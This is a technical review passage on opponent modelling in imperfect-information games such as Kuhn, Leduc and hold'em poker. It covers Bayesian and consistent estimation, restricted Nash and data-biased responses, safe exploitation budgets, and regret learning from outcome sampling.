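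| What player 1 sees | Likelihood | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet, player 1 folds | $(b+k)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| bet, player 1 calls, jack | $b/2$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| bet, player 1 calls, king | $k/2$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| check, jack | $(1-b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| check, king | $(1-k)/2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

Folding to a bet, however often, gives no evidence about which opponent this is. A call that reveals a jack rules out the first opponent, and each call that reveals a king doubles the odds in favour of that opponent. If the two opponents were equally likely at the start, five calls that all reveal kings make the odds 32 to 1, but each of those calls costs 1 chip more than folding.

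In Kuhn poker, even a player who folds to every bet can work out $b$ and $k$ from how often each card appears after a check, because the jack and king are equally likely. A player who folds to the first bet in a longer game learns less, because they never see how the opponent would have played the later rounds.

### The bias in showdown records

Ignoring folded hands and counting only what the opponent did with cards we have seen gives a wrong estimate of their strategy, because whether we see the cards depends on how the opponent played them.

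Suppose player 2 bets half of their jacks and all of their kings, and player 1 calls a third of the time with the queen. In 120 hands where player 1 checks the queen, the typical numbers are:

| Player 2's card | Bets, player 1 calls | Bets, player 1 folds | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 10 | 20 (hidden) | 30 |
| King | 20 | 40 (hidden) | 0 |

Player 1 has seen 40 jacks, and player 2 bet 10 of them, so the count gives $b=1/4$ instead of the true 1/2. With $k=1$, calling is right only if $b$ is above 1/3, so the biased estimate leads player 1 to fold when calling is better. If player 1 then calls less often, fewer of the bluffs reach a showdown and the estimate falls further.

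The likelihood corrects this by including the 60 folded hands. One way to find the best fit is to divide those hands between the two cards using the current estimate, recount, and repeat. With $b=1/4$ and $k=1$, a fifth of the bets come from jacks, so 12 of the folded hands count as jacks. The new estimate is $22/52$, or 0.42. The next two estimates are 0.48 and 0.50, and they converge to the true value of 1/2. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Nguyen and colleagues use in both of their estimation methods.

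Southey and colleagues describe a similar failure in Vexbot, then a leading opponent-modelling program, which relied on observed frequencies. Vexbot could come to model an opponent as always having a winning hand at showdown. It would then fold so often that it never made the observations needed to correct the model.

### What to assume about unseen decisions

Southey and colleagues used two kinds of prior. In Leduc poker, they gave every information set its own Dirichlet prior, which acts like a few imaginary observations of each action. These priors are independent, so evidence from one information set doesn't affect the others, and an information set that no hand has reached keeps its prior probabilities.

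A uniform prior can be a problem. In Kuhn poker, it implies that player 2 folds half of their kings to a bet. Betting the queen then appears to win half a chip on average, but it loses half a chip on average against a player 2 who always calls with the king and folds the jack.

The prior can also be centred on an equilibrium strategy, so that observations shift the estimate away from equilibrium. Suppose the prior counts as 30 imaginary jacks, of which player 2 bet 10. If player 1 observes 20 real jacks without selection bias, and player 2 bet 10 of those, the estimate of $b$ is $20/50$, or 0.4. At decisions with no observations, the estimate stays at the equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm started from an approximate equilibrium in this way for large poker games in 2011, though their method did not guarantee how good the resulting strategy would be.

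With either kind of independent prior, what the model learns about one decision doesn't inform its predictions about others, and in full hold'em a player will almost never see the same information set twice. Southey and colleagues therefore had an expert design a family of strategies with ten parameters, including how strong a hand the opponent needs to start the betting and how often they bluff compared with equilibrium. One revealed bluff then changes the model's predictions for many other hands.

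The experiments used matches of 200 hands. In Leduc, the Bayesian players learned quickly and won more than Vexbot did. In hold'em, the Bayesian player was slightly ahead, and only late in the match. The opponents were drawn from the same priors that the Bayesian players used, which is the most favourable test possible.

### Ganzfried's consistency result

The exact posterior is too expensive to compute except in small games, so Southey and colleagues sampled 1,000 strategies from the prior and calculated posterior weights only for those. They tried three ways of using the weights:

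- **Bayesian best response** (BBR) responds to the weighted average of the samples.
- **Max a posteriori response** (MAP) responds to the sample with the largest weight.
- **Thompson's response** picks a sample at random according to the weights and responds to that.

In Leduc, one sample dominated the others within 20 hands, so all three soon behaved almost identically.

In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Sam Ganzfried shows that the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. He calls a method consistent if its model approaches a fixed opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows, regardless of which strategies the method sampled, and none of the three methods meets this definition.

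The simplest counterexample is in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but the sampled strategies play it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No weighted average of them can play rock more than 50% of the time.

BBR can fail even when the right average exists. Let the true strategy be uniform and the samples be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Giving each sample a weight of one third reproduces the true strategy exactly. But Bayes' rule is looking for the single sample that best explains all the rounds. If the opponent plays each move equally often for $t$ rounds, the weights are proportional to

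$$0.032^{t/3},\qquad 0.018^{t/3},\qquad 0.030^{t/3}$$

After 300 rounds, the first sample has more than 99% of the weight. The model then predicts that scissors will win 0.2 a round, although every move breaks even.

The fault lies in the sampling, since the average of the exact posterior would be consistent under suitable observations. Ganzfried's alternative, full max a posteriori estimation (FMAP), searches all strategies for the most probable one. It describes the opponent by sequence probabilities $y_r$, where $y_r$ is the product of the opponent's own action probabilities along a sequence $r$. It then maximises

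$$\sum_r(\alpha_r-1)\log y_r+\sum_t\log\Big(\sum_{r\in o_t}q_r\,y_r\Big)$$

The first sum comes from the prior, where every $\alpha_r$ is at least 1. In the second, $o_t$ contains the sequences that fit what the player saw in hand $t$, and $q_r$ weights each sequence by the probabilities of the chance events. In the queen example, a hand in which player 1 folds to a bet contributes $\log((b+k)/2)$.

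This formulation makes each hand's likelihood a weighted sum of the unknowns, even if the opponent acted several times. The whole expression is then concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum, and a standard gradient method can find it.

FMAP is consistent under two main conditions. The observations must be enough to distinguish the opponent's strategy from every other, and play must keep reaching all of the opponent's information sets. FMAP also assumes a fixed opponent and a game with known rules.

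Ganzfried tested it in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, for 3,000 hands each. The other methods used ten sampled strategies.

| Player 1's method | Expected profit per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| FMAP | 0.573 |
| BBR | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| MAP | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |

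FMAP overtook the sampling methods within the first hundred hands. But even BBR earned about 97% of the maximum, so in this test having any reasonable model mattered much more than having a consistent one. The opponents were also very weak, since they chose their probabilities at random and often folded kings.

When CFR runs in real time, it can get counterfactual values for unobserved paths of play from an opponent model or from reweighted results of other hands, as in outcome sampling. Ganzfried, however, writes that it would require an opponent model to supply these "baseline counterfactual values".

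### Scaling up and using a library

FMAP has to optimise over all of the opponent's information sets, including those that no observed hand could have reached. In a large version of Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game, some of Nguyen and colleagues' FMAP runs hadn't finished after six days.

The first method, OISR, solves a similar problem but keeps only the information sets that fit at least one observation. The rest stay at their prior values, which doesn't change the optimum. In Leduc and a smaller version of the negotiation game, OISR gave about equally good responses and ran 269 times faster on average when the learner acted first, and 32 times faster when the learner acted second.

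The second method, SLME, uses a library of possible strategies but avoids BBR's mistake. It assumes that the opponent picks a strategy from the library before each hand, and estimates how often they pick each one. In the second rock-paper-scissors example, it would find the correct weights of one third.

Each model's score measures how much the learner lost by responding to the model instead of the true strategy. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than assuming that the opponent acts uniformly at random. Against opponents who used the library, SLME scored below 0.01 after one hand per opponent information set, or 468 hands in Leduc. Methods without a library did worse even with 100 times as many hands.

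Against opponents outside the library, SLME did no better than the uniform model. OISR scored 0.058 in Leduc, but only after about 47,000 hands. A library therefore helps a lot when it covers how people actually play, but very little otherwise. These outside opponents had random action probabilities that were unrelated from one decision to the next, which makes such opponents harder to learn than a player with consistent habits.

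The paper also replaces Ganzfried's conditions with a requirement that the learner keep trying every sequence of their own actions with some minimum average frequency. Always playing the best response to the current model doesn't meet this requirement. When the requirement is met, the model may still converge to a strategy other than the opponent's, but only to one that is observationally equivalent.

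Zhang, Imani and Lan (2024), in *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information*, prove a similar limit for a method that uses the posterior inside CFR, weighting the regrets by the probability of each opponent type, such as aggressive or conservative. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the types that fit the observations, but it can't distinguish between types that would produce the same observations.

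### Constraining the opponent instead of choosing a best guess

Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, use the observations to limit which strategies the opponent could be playing, then assume the strongest opponent within those limits. This avoids choosing a prior.

The method uses two kinds of limit, both confidence intervals. The first is for how often each of the player's own hands occurs with each public sequence of actions. It includes folded hands, so it has no showdown bias. The second is for how often each possible showdown occurs.

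In the queen example, suppose player 1 knows only that player 2 bets half the time, so $b+k=1$. If we consider only this situation, the strongest such opponent has $b=1/4$ and $k=3/4$, which makes calling and folding equally good for player 1. Showdown data would narrow the possible values of $b$ and $k$.

To find the strategies in larger games, constrained CFR gives each limit $i$ a penalty weight $\lambda_i$. If $f_i$ measures how far the modelled opponent exceeds the limit, the update is

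$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max(\lambda_i+\alpha f_i,\,0)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The algorithm subtracts the penalties from the modelled opponent's counterfactual values, while the player uses ordinary CFR. As the data and the number of iterations grow, the player's average strategy approaches a best response to the real opponent.

Davis and colleagues tested this in Leduc, collecting data with a strategy that never folded and otherwise acted at random. With 99% confidence intervals, the resulting strategy beat equilibrium play after fewer than 100 observed hands on average, and in all ten runs after fewer than 200. Narrower intervals led to faster improvement once there was plenty of data, but to poor results at first. The intervals often contradicted each other slightly, in which case the algorithm looked for the strategy that violated them least. These results exclude the chips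 lost while collecting the data.

### Opponents who change

All these methods treat old hands as evidence about the opponent's current strategy. If the opponent changes, more data can make the model worse.

Bard and Bowling (2007), in *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker*, estimated an opponent's changing strategy in Kuhn poker. Their program tracks many guesses, called particles, about how often player 2 bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen. After each hand, it changes the particles at random in case the player's strategy has changed, then weights each one by how likely it makes the observed hand. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so particles that predict recent hands poorly tend to disappear.

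The program played 1,000 hands against opponents who either changed strategy gradually or sometimes switched to a random new one. Equilibrium play would have lost about 55 chips in each match, while a fixed strategy chosen to beat random play would have broken even. The program made a profit against every opponent when it correctly assumed how they changed. It lost almost 22 chips when it assumed that an opponent who switched after 5% of hands was playing a fixed strategy.

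The program can also estimate the rate of change as it plays. This worked well even when it assumed drifting and the opponent was switching, or the other way round. Its results were at most 9 chips per match worse than when it assumed the right kind of change. But these opponents changed at random. Bard and Bowling point out that strong human players don't change at random, and an opponent who notices that we are modelling them may change to mislead us.

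Fast learning is important. Hoehn and colleagues found that even in Kuhn poker, a few hundred hands are too few to exploit an opponent fully, though enough to do better than equilibrium. They also found that some equilibrium strategies reveal more about the opponent than others. For example, in one equilibrium strategy player 1 checks with every card, and so never sees how player 2 responds to a bet. Player 1 can learn this by playing another equilibrium strategy, which has the same worst-case guarantee.

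### Language models as opponent modellers

*Game Arena* (2026) tests whether language models can adapt to each other in two-player no-limit hold'em. The models are told to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. Each pair plays 20,000 hands in total, in episodes of 100, and plays every deal twice with the seats and cards swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

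The organisers reveal both players' cards after every hand, even when someone folded, to speed up opponent modelling. This removes showdown bias and the need to sum probabilities over the possible hidden cards. The test measures how well language models use a short, complete record, but not whether they can infer a strategy from the partial record that players normally get. Winnings also depend on how well each model plays before it has learned anything about its opponent.

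## Responding to an opponent model that may be wrong

An opponent model gives CFR the action probabilities that live play doesn't show. The program fixes player 2's strategy to the modelled one, $\hat\sigma_2$, calculates counterfactual values against it and updates only player 1's regrets.

The average strategy then approaches a best response to the model, and falls short of it by exactly player 1's external regret:

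$$b_1(\hat\sigma_2)-u_1(\bar\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2)=R_1^T$$

Once player 2's strategy is fixed, the circularity that prevents backward solving disappears. One pass from the end of the game then finds an exact best response, so CFR isn't strictly necessary. It becomes useful when player 2 can change part of their strategy in response.

### The cost of an error

In the queen example, suppose player 1 always checks, then calls a bet with a king and folds a jack. After the check, player 2 always bets a king ($k=1$) and never bets a queen. If player 1 calls with the queen with probability $c$ and player 2 bluffs with the jack with probability $b$, player 1's expected payoff per hand dealt is $(3bc-b-c)/6$.

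| Player 1's response with the queen | Player 2 never bluffs | Player 2 always bets the jack |
|---|---|---|
| always fold | 0 | −1/6 |
| call a third of the time (equilibrium) | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| always call | −1/6 | +1/6 |

If the model has $b=0$, the best response is to fold. Folding saves 1/6 of a chip compared with calling if the model is right, but loses 1/3 if player 2 always bets the jack. Compared with equilibrium play, folding gains 1/18 at best and loses 1/9 at worst.

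A player who can assign probabilities to the two opponents should fold if the first is more than twice as likely as the second, because the average bluffing frequency is then below one third. The player can respond to the average because the payoff against a distribution of strategies equals the payoff against its mean. Ganzfried (2025) uses this result in *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games* to justify working with one model strategy. But those probabilities may be wrong too, and an opponent can manipulate them. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes opponents who play one way at first, then exploit the player's response to it.

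Best responses are also fragile against opponents who aren't trying to deceive anyone. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built models of seven limit hold'em programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified game. One program, A60, was so weak that the best response to its model won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, while an approximate equilibrium strategy beat it by 93 thousandths per hand.

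The simplest precaution is to toss a biased coin before each hand to choose between the best response to the model and an equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies, no method offers a better trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that any strategy that comes within $1-\lambda$ of the best payoff when the model is right must risk falling $1+\lambda$ short when it is wrong, and the coin toss achieves exactly this. Much better trade-offs are possible in larger games.

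### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues add a hidden chance event at the start of each hand. With probability $p$, player 2 has to follow the model, and otherwise player 2 plays freely. Player 1 doesn't know which case applies. CFR then solves this modified game, using for player 1

$$v_1(I)=p\,v_1^{\text{model}}(I)+(1-p)\,v_1^{\text{free}}(I)$$

Only player 1 and the free version of player 2 update their regrets. At $p=0$ the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. For values in between, it is a restricted Nash response. This differs from a best response to a mixture of the model and a fixed equilibrium strategy, because the free version of player 2 adapts to player 1's new strategy. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) applies sampled CFR to the same construction.

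In the queen example with a model that never bluffs, the combined opponent bluffs with probability $(1-p)b'$, where $b'$ is the free player's bluffing probability. If $p$ is above 2/3, the combined probability can't reach one third, so player 1 always folds. If $p$ is below 2/3, the free player can bluff often enough to make folding every queen a mistake, and player 1 calls a third of the time, as in equilibrium.

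The restricted response does at least as well against the model as any strategy with the same or lower exploitability. Suppose its exploitability is $\varepsilon$ and the value of the game to player 1 is $v$. The free player exploits it fully, so player 1 gets $v-\varepsilon$ against the free player. Any alternative with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ gets at least $v-\varepsilon$ against the free player. If it also did better against the model, it would do better in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted response is optimal in that game.

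Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ for each program so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100. The table shows results in full hold'em for three of the seven programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages and worst results cover all seven and the approximate equilibrium strategy.

| Modelled program | Best response: against it | Average | Worst | Restricted response: against it | Average | Worst |
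|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | −231 | 85 | 43 | −23 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | −109 | 112 | 58 | −24 |

The restricted responses kept much of the profit against the two stronger programs and about a quarter of it against A60, without the heavy losses against other opponents. But the equilibrium strategy and the seven restricted responses taken together both averaged 56 against the same eight opponents. A robust response reduces the loss from a wrong guess about the opponent, but it can beat equilibrium play only if the guess is right.

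The first small departures from equilibrium tend to gain the most for the risk they add. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found that in Leduc poker, a response with $p=0.5$ to an opponent who called too often captured 46% of the best response's gain at 6% of its exploitability. A large game has many deviations, and a restricted response can choose those that gain the most for the exposure they create. The queen example has only one, so the response switches at $p=2/3$.

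The right $p$ depends on the game and the opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* gives 0.95 or 0.99 as typical for the 2007 method, much higher than the value in the Leduc example. It makes more sense to compute responses for several values of $p$ and compare their exploitability than to treat $p$ as the probability that the model is correct.

### Data-biased response

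A single $p$ treats the whole model as equally reliable, although the player may have seen some decisions thousands of times and others never. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled an aggressive program from a million hands with all cards revealed, and assumed that it would call at any decision they had not observed. Raising $p$ improved the restricted response's result against the model but eventually worsened it against the real program. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 hands, a higher $p$ made the response both more exploitable and less profitable.

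Their data-biased response sets a separate probability at each information set:

$$\sigma_2(I,a)=P(I)\,\hat\sigma_2(I,a)+(1-P(I))\,\sigma_2'(I,a)$$

Here $\sigma_2'$ is the free player's strategy, and $P(I)$ depends on $n$, the number of times the player has seen the opponent act at $I$. When $n$ is zero, $P(I)$ is zero and the opponent is completely free at $I$, so the model needs no default action.

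Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for $P(I)$. The table compares them in the queen example by how many jacks player 1 must see, all of them checked, before the response is to fold every queen. It assumes a maximum confidence of 1.

| Rule for $P(I)$ | Checked jacks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 after the first observation | 1 |
| $n/(n+1)$ | 3 |
| $n/10$, up to 1 | 7 |
| 0 until the tenth observation, then 1 | 10 |

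The first rule still overfitted in hold'em, so the default action had not been the only problem. The other three rules did not overfit, even at maximum confidence. With 100 or 1,000 hands, responses using the $n/10$ rule gained very little, but they became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum confidence was below 1. They also worked when the training data came from the program playing itself. Such data had been useless for restricted Nash responses, since it contains no information about positions that the program avoids.

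The second rule has a Bayesian justification. With $P(I)=n/(s+n)$, the response maximises the player's expected payoff under the least favourable prior that is worth at most $s$ imaginary observations at each information set. With $s=1$ and two checked jacks, this prior adds one imaginary bluff. The estimate of $b$ is then one third, and one more checked jack lowers it below the threshold for calling.

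### Safe exploitation

Neither method ensures that the player will do at least as well overall as an equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can have this guarantee and still exploit an opponent, which Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured was impossible. The player risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

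Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, call these mistakes gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's. The player keeps a budget $B^t$, starting at zero, and updates it after each hand:

$$B^{t+1}=B^t+u_1(\sigma_1^t,\tau_2^t)-v$$

The strategy $\tau_2^t$ is the most damaging one that still takes the action player 2 was seen to take with the card they held. The budget therefore counts only what the opponent has certainly given away, and winnings from good cards don't increase it. In one version of the method, the player uses an equilibrium strategy until the budget is at least as large as the exploitability of the best response to the model, and then plays that response. This version requires both players' cards to be visible after every hand.

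Suppose player 1 is using the equilibrium strategy in the queen example, and player 2 checks a king and then shows it. Player 1 calls with a third of queens, and betting the king would have won an extra chip from each of those calls, so the mistake is worth 1/6 × 1/3, or 1/18. After two such hands the budget is 1/9, which is the exploitability of folding every queen, so player 1 can now fold every queen for one hand. If player 2 bets and reveals a jack in that hand, the budget returns to zero, but if player 2 checks a jack, it rises to 1/6.

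The guarantee can rule out profitable exploitation. Never bluffing is not a gift in Kuhn poker, because player 1's equilibrium strategies leave player 2 indifferent between betting and checking the jack. If player 2 makes no other mistake, the budget stays at zero and player 1 can never switch to the strategy that would exploit the missing bluffs.

In large games, the player usually has only an approximate equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. This gives a weaker guarantee, but a program can use it without solving the game exactly.

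### A fixed risk per hand

A program can also accept a small risk on every hand and check the size of that risk before playing. Li and Huang's program models only those deviations from equilibrium action frequencies that are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. It then computes data-biased responses at several confidence levels. Before using a response, it calculates the exploitability of the complete strategy and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a limit. An error in the model can make the response less profitable, but can't make its expected loss exceed the limit (apart from a small numerical error).

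The test used 24 Leduc opponents over 800 hands, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. Gains are measured relative to equilibrium play over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between best response to the model and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response with fixed $p=0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
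| Response checked against the limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The coin toss earned slightly more but was almost 14 times as exploitable as the limit allowed. The fixed response did nearly as well as the checked one, so the main benefit of checking is the guarantee rather than the extra profit. This benefit is clearest against opponents who adapt. The checked program never lost more than 0.063 per hand in expectation against an opponent that computed a new best response whenever the program changed strategy, while the same program without a limit lost 1.79.

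These checks need a game small enough to calculate an exact best response. In Leduc, the calculation took about three milliseconds. The limit also doesn't help the program find an opponent's mistakes. The program made no statistically clear gain against 11 of the 24 opponents, and when an opponent's errors were spread thinly over many decisions, 800 hands were rarely enough to confirm any of them.

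A player can also use a safe strategy to collect better data. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, starts with all strategies whose worst-case payoff stays above a chosen floor, so any of them is safe however bad the model is. A linear programme then finds the one that most often reaches the decision the player wants to learn about, and the player carries those hands to a showdown where possible. Allowing a larger worst-case loss can yield more observations, but with diminishing returns. Against a simulated opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, a million hands collected partly this way raised the gain the method could guarantee by about 43%, compared with using public actions alone.

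### Choosing among prepared strategies

Computing a new response during a match can take too long, so Johanson and colleagues prepared restricted responses to four programs in advance and used UCB1 to choose among them. UCB1 picks the strategy with the highest sum of average winnings so far and a bonus that is larger for strategies it has tried less often. The player never has to identify the opponent or estimate its action probabilities.

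In matches of 1,000 hands, this player beat all four programs. It also won more than the equilibrium strategy against two competition programs that had not been used to prepare it. A set of four ordinary best responses did badly against those two, and its good average against the original four came entirely from its results against one very weak program.

Luck still has a large effect on the results of a match this long. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of one hand at about 6 small bets. If the player tries each strategy for 250 hands, the standard error of each strategy's average result is about 0.38 small bets, which is larger than most of the differences between the restricted responses. UCB1 will therefore often pick the wrong strategy, which is partly why robust strategies suit this method.

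### Counter-strategies with limited search depth

In very large games, a program may have time to search only a few moves ahead. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) adapted best responses and restricted Nash responses to this setting. The restricted response uses a neural network's estimate of the value under optimal play beyond the search limit, so it does not account for any mistakes the opponent would make there.

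For example, if player 2 folds half of their kings to a bet and never calls with the jack, betting the queen has a counterfactual value of +1/12. A search that stops after the bet and assumes good play from there would value the bet at −1/6, so player 1 would check instead.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) lets the search use everything the opponent model predicts about play after the search limit. At the limit, each player chooses a complete strategy for the rest of the game from a short list, and the program looks up the expected payoff for that pair of strategies. The free version of the opponent can choose among several strategies, while the modelled version must follow the model. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the gain against opponents whose mistakes came after the limit. The method takes the model as given, so it can't correct the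 model's errors.

Programs that search during play also need constraints to keep the new strategy consistent with the earlier one. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) requires the adapted strategy to be no more exploitable than the one the program would have played without adapting. Milec and colleagues note that methods which leave the model out of the part being searched have stronger guarantees but are less able to exploit the opponent.

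### The case for playing equilibrium

Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2007) calls equilibrium play "playing to not lose". It needs no data, and an opponent can't exploit it by playing deceptively. It also wins when opponents make certain mistakes. In the 2007 hold'em tests, the approximate equilibrium strategy beat all seven programs.

The case is strongest when matches are short or opponents are strong. Li and Huang estimate that it takes around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium 10%. By then the match may be over, and a strong opponent may have changed strategy.

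Against weak players, though, equilibrium play wins much less than it could. It won 93 per hand from A60, while the restricted response won 582. This matters most when total winnings decide the result. Johanson and Bowling report that in two successive years, the winner of the bankroll event at the annual computer poker competition had lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first. However, the designers of many top programs built them around weaknesses they expected to be common, so these results are stronger evidence for exploitation in general than for learning a model of each opponent during play.

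## Learning during play without an opponent model

A player can also ignore the opponent's strategy and update regrets from the results of the hands they play. Outcome sampling allows this because its update doesn't need the opponent's probabilities when the opponent's real choices produced the sample.

### How the opponent's probabilities cancel

In self-play, the weight of a sampled play $z$ includes the probabilities for chance and the opponent, and the program divides by $q(z)$, the probability of sampling that play. In live play, chance deals the cards and the opponent chooses their own actions. Let $\sigma'$ be the strategy that the player actually uses, including any exploration. The probability of the play is then $q(z)=\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)\,\pi_i^{\sigma'}(z)$, and the factor for chance and the opponent cancels:

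$$w=\frac{u_i(z)\,\pi_i^\sigma(z[I]a^*,z)}{\pi_i^{\sigma'}(z)}$$

The player knows everything that remains, which is the payoff and their own action probabilities.

Suppose player 1 checks half of their queens and calls half of the bets that follow. Winning 2 chips by calling gives a weight of 2 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2), or 8. The self-play calculation gave the same number, but it also used the probabilities of the deal and of player 2's bet. Folding gives a weight of −4 whichever card player 2 held, so it doesn't matter that the card stays hidden.

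The estimate is right on average for whatever strategy the opponent used in that hand, even if they change it in the next. But the player has to know the payoff of every hand and keep trying every action, including those that currently look bad. To bound the regret, Lanctot and colleagues also assume that the player knows the number of hands in advance, because the right amount of exploration depends on it.

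### Payoff-only regret matching

*A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2001) had already used the same reweighting for games with a single decision. Its players know only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received. They don't know the payoff table, what their opponents did, or how many opponents they have.

The 2001 procedure estimates the conditional regret for playing $j$ rather than $k$ from the rounds in which the player really did play $k$:

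$$\hat D(j,k)=\frac1t\left[\sum_{\text{rounds with }k}\frac{x^\tau(j)}{x^\tau(k)}\,u^\tau-\sum_{\text{rounds with }j}u^\tau\right]$$

Here $x^\tau$ is the player's mixture in round $\tau$ and $u^\tau$ is the payoff. Suppose you play rock half the time and paper a quarter of the time against an opponent who always plays rock. Replacing rock with paper would gain 1 in half of the rounds, or 1/2 per round. You play paper in a quarter of the rounds, and each win counts as (1/2) ÷ (1/4) = 2, so the estimate is also 1/2 per round on average.

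The player then treats these estimates as the real regrets, but chooses an action at random with a small probability that shrinks over time. If all players do this, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, as they do when everyone can see everything.

### The cost of exploring

Exploration costs money because the player sometimes has to choose an action they believe is worse. It also produces very noisy estimates.

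Suppose player 2 always bets the king and never bluffs. Player 1 always checks the queen and has learned to fold to a bet, but still calls 5% of the time to explore. Each of these calls loses 1 chip more than folding, so exploring loses an average of only 0.05 chips per bet from player 2.

The noise is much larger. A losing call is counted as −2 ÷ 0.05, which lowers the total regret for calling by 40. A fold is counted as −1 ÷ 0.95, which raises the total by about 1.05, because the estimate treats the call that player 1 didn't make as worth zero. These updates correctly average −1 per bet. But if the total is at −10, there is a 60% chance that the next ten responses are all folds, which would make the total positive and lead player 1 to call more.

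If player 1 explores only 1% of the time, the calls cost less but each one changes the total by 200. A baseline would reduce these swings, but player 1 would still need to make some calls to learn it.

Longer games make the problem worse, because exploring separately at each decision leaves some sequences of actions extremely rare. Farina and Sandholm point out that the 2009 regret bound then grows exponentially with the length of the game. The bound also leaves out the losses caused by exploring. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*, similarly criticise work on sampled CFR in general for measuring regret for one strategy while the player uses another.

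### An algorithm for an unknown game

In Farina and Sandholm's solution, the player decides once per hand whether to explore. In the simpler version of their algorithm, the player tosses a biased coin before each hand. With probability $\beta$, they explore throughout the hand, and otherwise they follow the learned strategy throughout.

With 20 decisions, two actions at each and 10% exploration, exploring separately at each decision gives the least likely sequence a probability of 0.05^20, or about 10^−26. Using a single toss to decide whether to explore for the whole game raises this to 0.1 × 0.5^20, or about 10^−7. The player can raise it further by choosing exploratory actions in proportion to the number of endings that follow them. If each of the 20 decisions is whether to stop or continue, there are 21 endings, and the player reaches each equally often when exploring. The smallest probability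 is then 0.1/21, or about 0.5%.

After the hand, the algorithm calculates the overall probability of the player's actions:

$$\gamma=(1-\beta)\prod_j x_j(a_j)+\beta\prod_j e_j(a_j)$$

The product runs over the decisions in the hand, where $a_j$ is the action taken, $x_j$ the learned strategy and $e_j$ the exploring one. The update then works backwards:

1. At the last decision, credit the chosen action with the payoff divided by $\gamma$, and the other actions with zero.
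2. Multiply that credit by the learned probability of the action just credited, and give the result to the action chosen at the previous decision.
3. Repeat until the first decision, then update the regrets at each decision along the way.

If the learned strategy always checks the queen and folds to a bet, and player 1 explores by choosing actions uniformly at random in 20% of hands, then checking and calling has a probability of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. Winning 2 this way gives the call a credit of 2 / 0.05 = 40.

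The player doesn't need to know the game tree. When a hand reaches a new decision, the algorithm creates a regret table for it.

The choice of $\beta$ trades regret from exploration against regret from noise. Over $T$ hands, the first is proportional to $\beta T$ and the second is of order $\sqrt T/\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to $T^{-1/4}$ balances them, making both of order $T^{3/4}$. Farina and Sandholm proved that their algorithm achieves this rate with high probability, even if the opponent reacts to earlier hands. Average regret therefore falls like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many hands.

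In self-play experiments on Kuhn and Leduc poker, the algorithm's average strategy was less exploitable than those of neural fictitious self-play, policy-gradient methods and the 2009 proposal for online outcome sampling, often by a factor of two to four. But the version tested set $\beta$ to $10\,t^{-1/4}$, with a maximum of 1, so it explored all the time for the first 10,000 hands, which is reasonable for finding an equilibrium but not for winning a match.

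### Estimating values from past results

*Online Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Repeated Imperfect Information Extensive Games* (2014) uses two estimators for the counterfactual values. The static estimator bases them on the distribution of all results so far. The dynamic estimator gives newer results more weight to adapt to opponents who change.

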